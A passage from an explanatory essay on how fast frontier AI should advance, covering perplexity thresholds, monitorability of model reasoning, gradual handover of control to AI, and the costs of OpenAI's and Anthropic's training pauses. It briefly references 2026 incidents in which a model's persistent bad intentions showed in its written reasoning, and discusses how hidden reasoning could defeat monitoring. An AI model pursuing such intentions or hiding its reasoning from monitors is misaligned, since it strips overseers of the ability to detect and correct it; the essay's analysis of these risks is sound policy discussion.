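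This is a sensible choice if progress is continuous. Loss falls fairly predictably as training computation grows, so a developer could anticipate a threshold and prepare for it. But perplexity would be a poor guide to several of the problems of 2026. OpenAI blamed the July incidents on persistence, not on better prediction of text. Changing the software around a model can also greatly increase what it achieves, even if the model stays the same, as happened when ARC Prize tested Astra in two set-ups. Altman and Brockman proposed using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and developers would have to rely on those to detect most of the abrupt changes.

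They wanted the first threshold to depend on monitorability, or how reliably people and software can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Brockman said detection may get harder because more of the reasoning in advanced models may be unwritten, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The July model's intentions had appeared in its written reasoning. If later models' intentions don't, the early warnings the gradualist case relies on could disappear without any jump in capability.

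Business Today reports that Altman also said he and Brockman strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. In 2023 and 2025, OpenAI had treated a gradual transition as safer because it gives people time to adapt. But people can also adapt to something they would have refused if offered it all at once. For example, a company that lets AI approve one more kind of decision every month never faces an obvious moment at which to object. Altman thought it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years like the last four.

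### The cost of slowing down

The first argument against slowing down is that it delays benefits to the people who use the models. OpenAI argued that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Restricting access delays some of those repairs, and OpenAI expected its safeguards for Astra to interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. As with GPT-2, whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how soon attackers will get something comparable elsewhere.

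Pauses also disadvantage the company that makes them. Brockman said that OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and complained that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. In 2023 Scott Alexander had suggested that OpenAI's speed could be defended by the fear of less careful rivals. By late 2026 OpenAI was using the same concern to argue for shared standards, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for common measures of progress and monitoring, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

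The pauses were short compared with those discussed in the older debate. If available computing power doubles every year, a developer that pauses for two weeks resumes with only about 3% more, so the compute overhang that Hadshar and Lintz feared would be small. At the industry's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, two weeks of progress is about half a point. A rival would gain little from such a pause, though OpenAI may have lost more ground during its longer hold on its largest run.

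Anthropic similarly delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. At the same pace, the delay would amount to about 1.6 points. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for slower development, warning that AI could advance faster than researchers learn to understand and control it. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Amodei later asked for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

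Amodei worried that AI would improve faster than people learn to control it, a gap that can widen even without a sudden leap in progress. Altman and Brockman's call for demonstrated safeguards at each threshold addresses the same gap, but a voluntary standard is easiest to keep when every serious competitor keeps it too. OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, even though they were competitively sensitive, so that other companies would have something to match.
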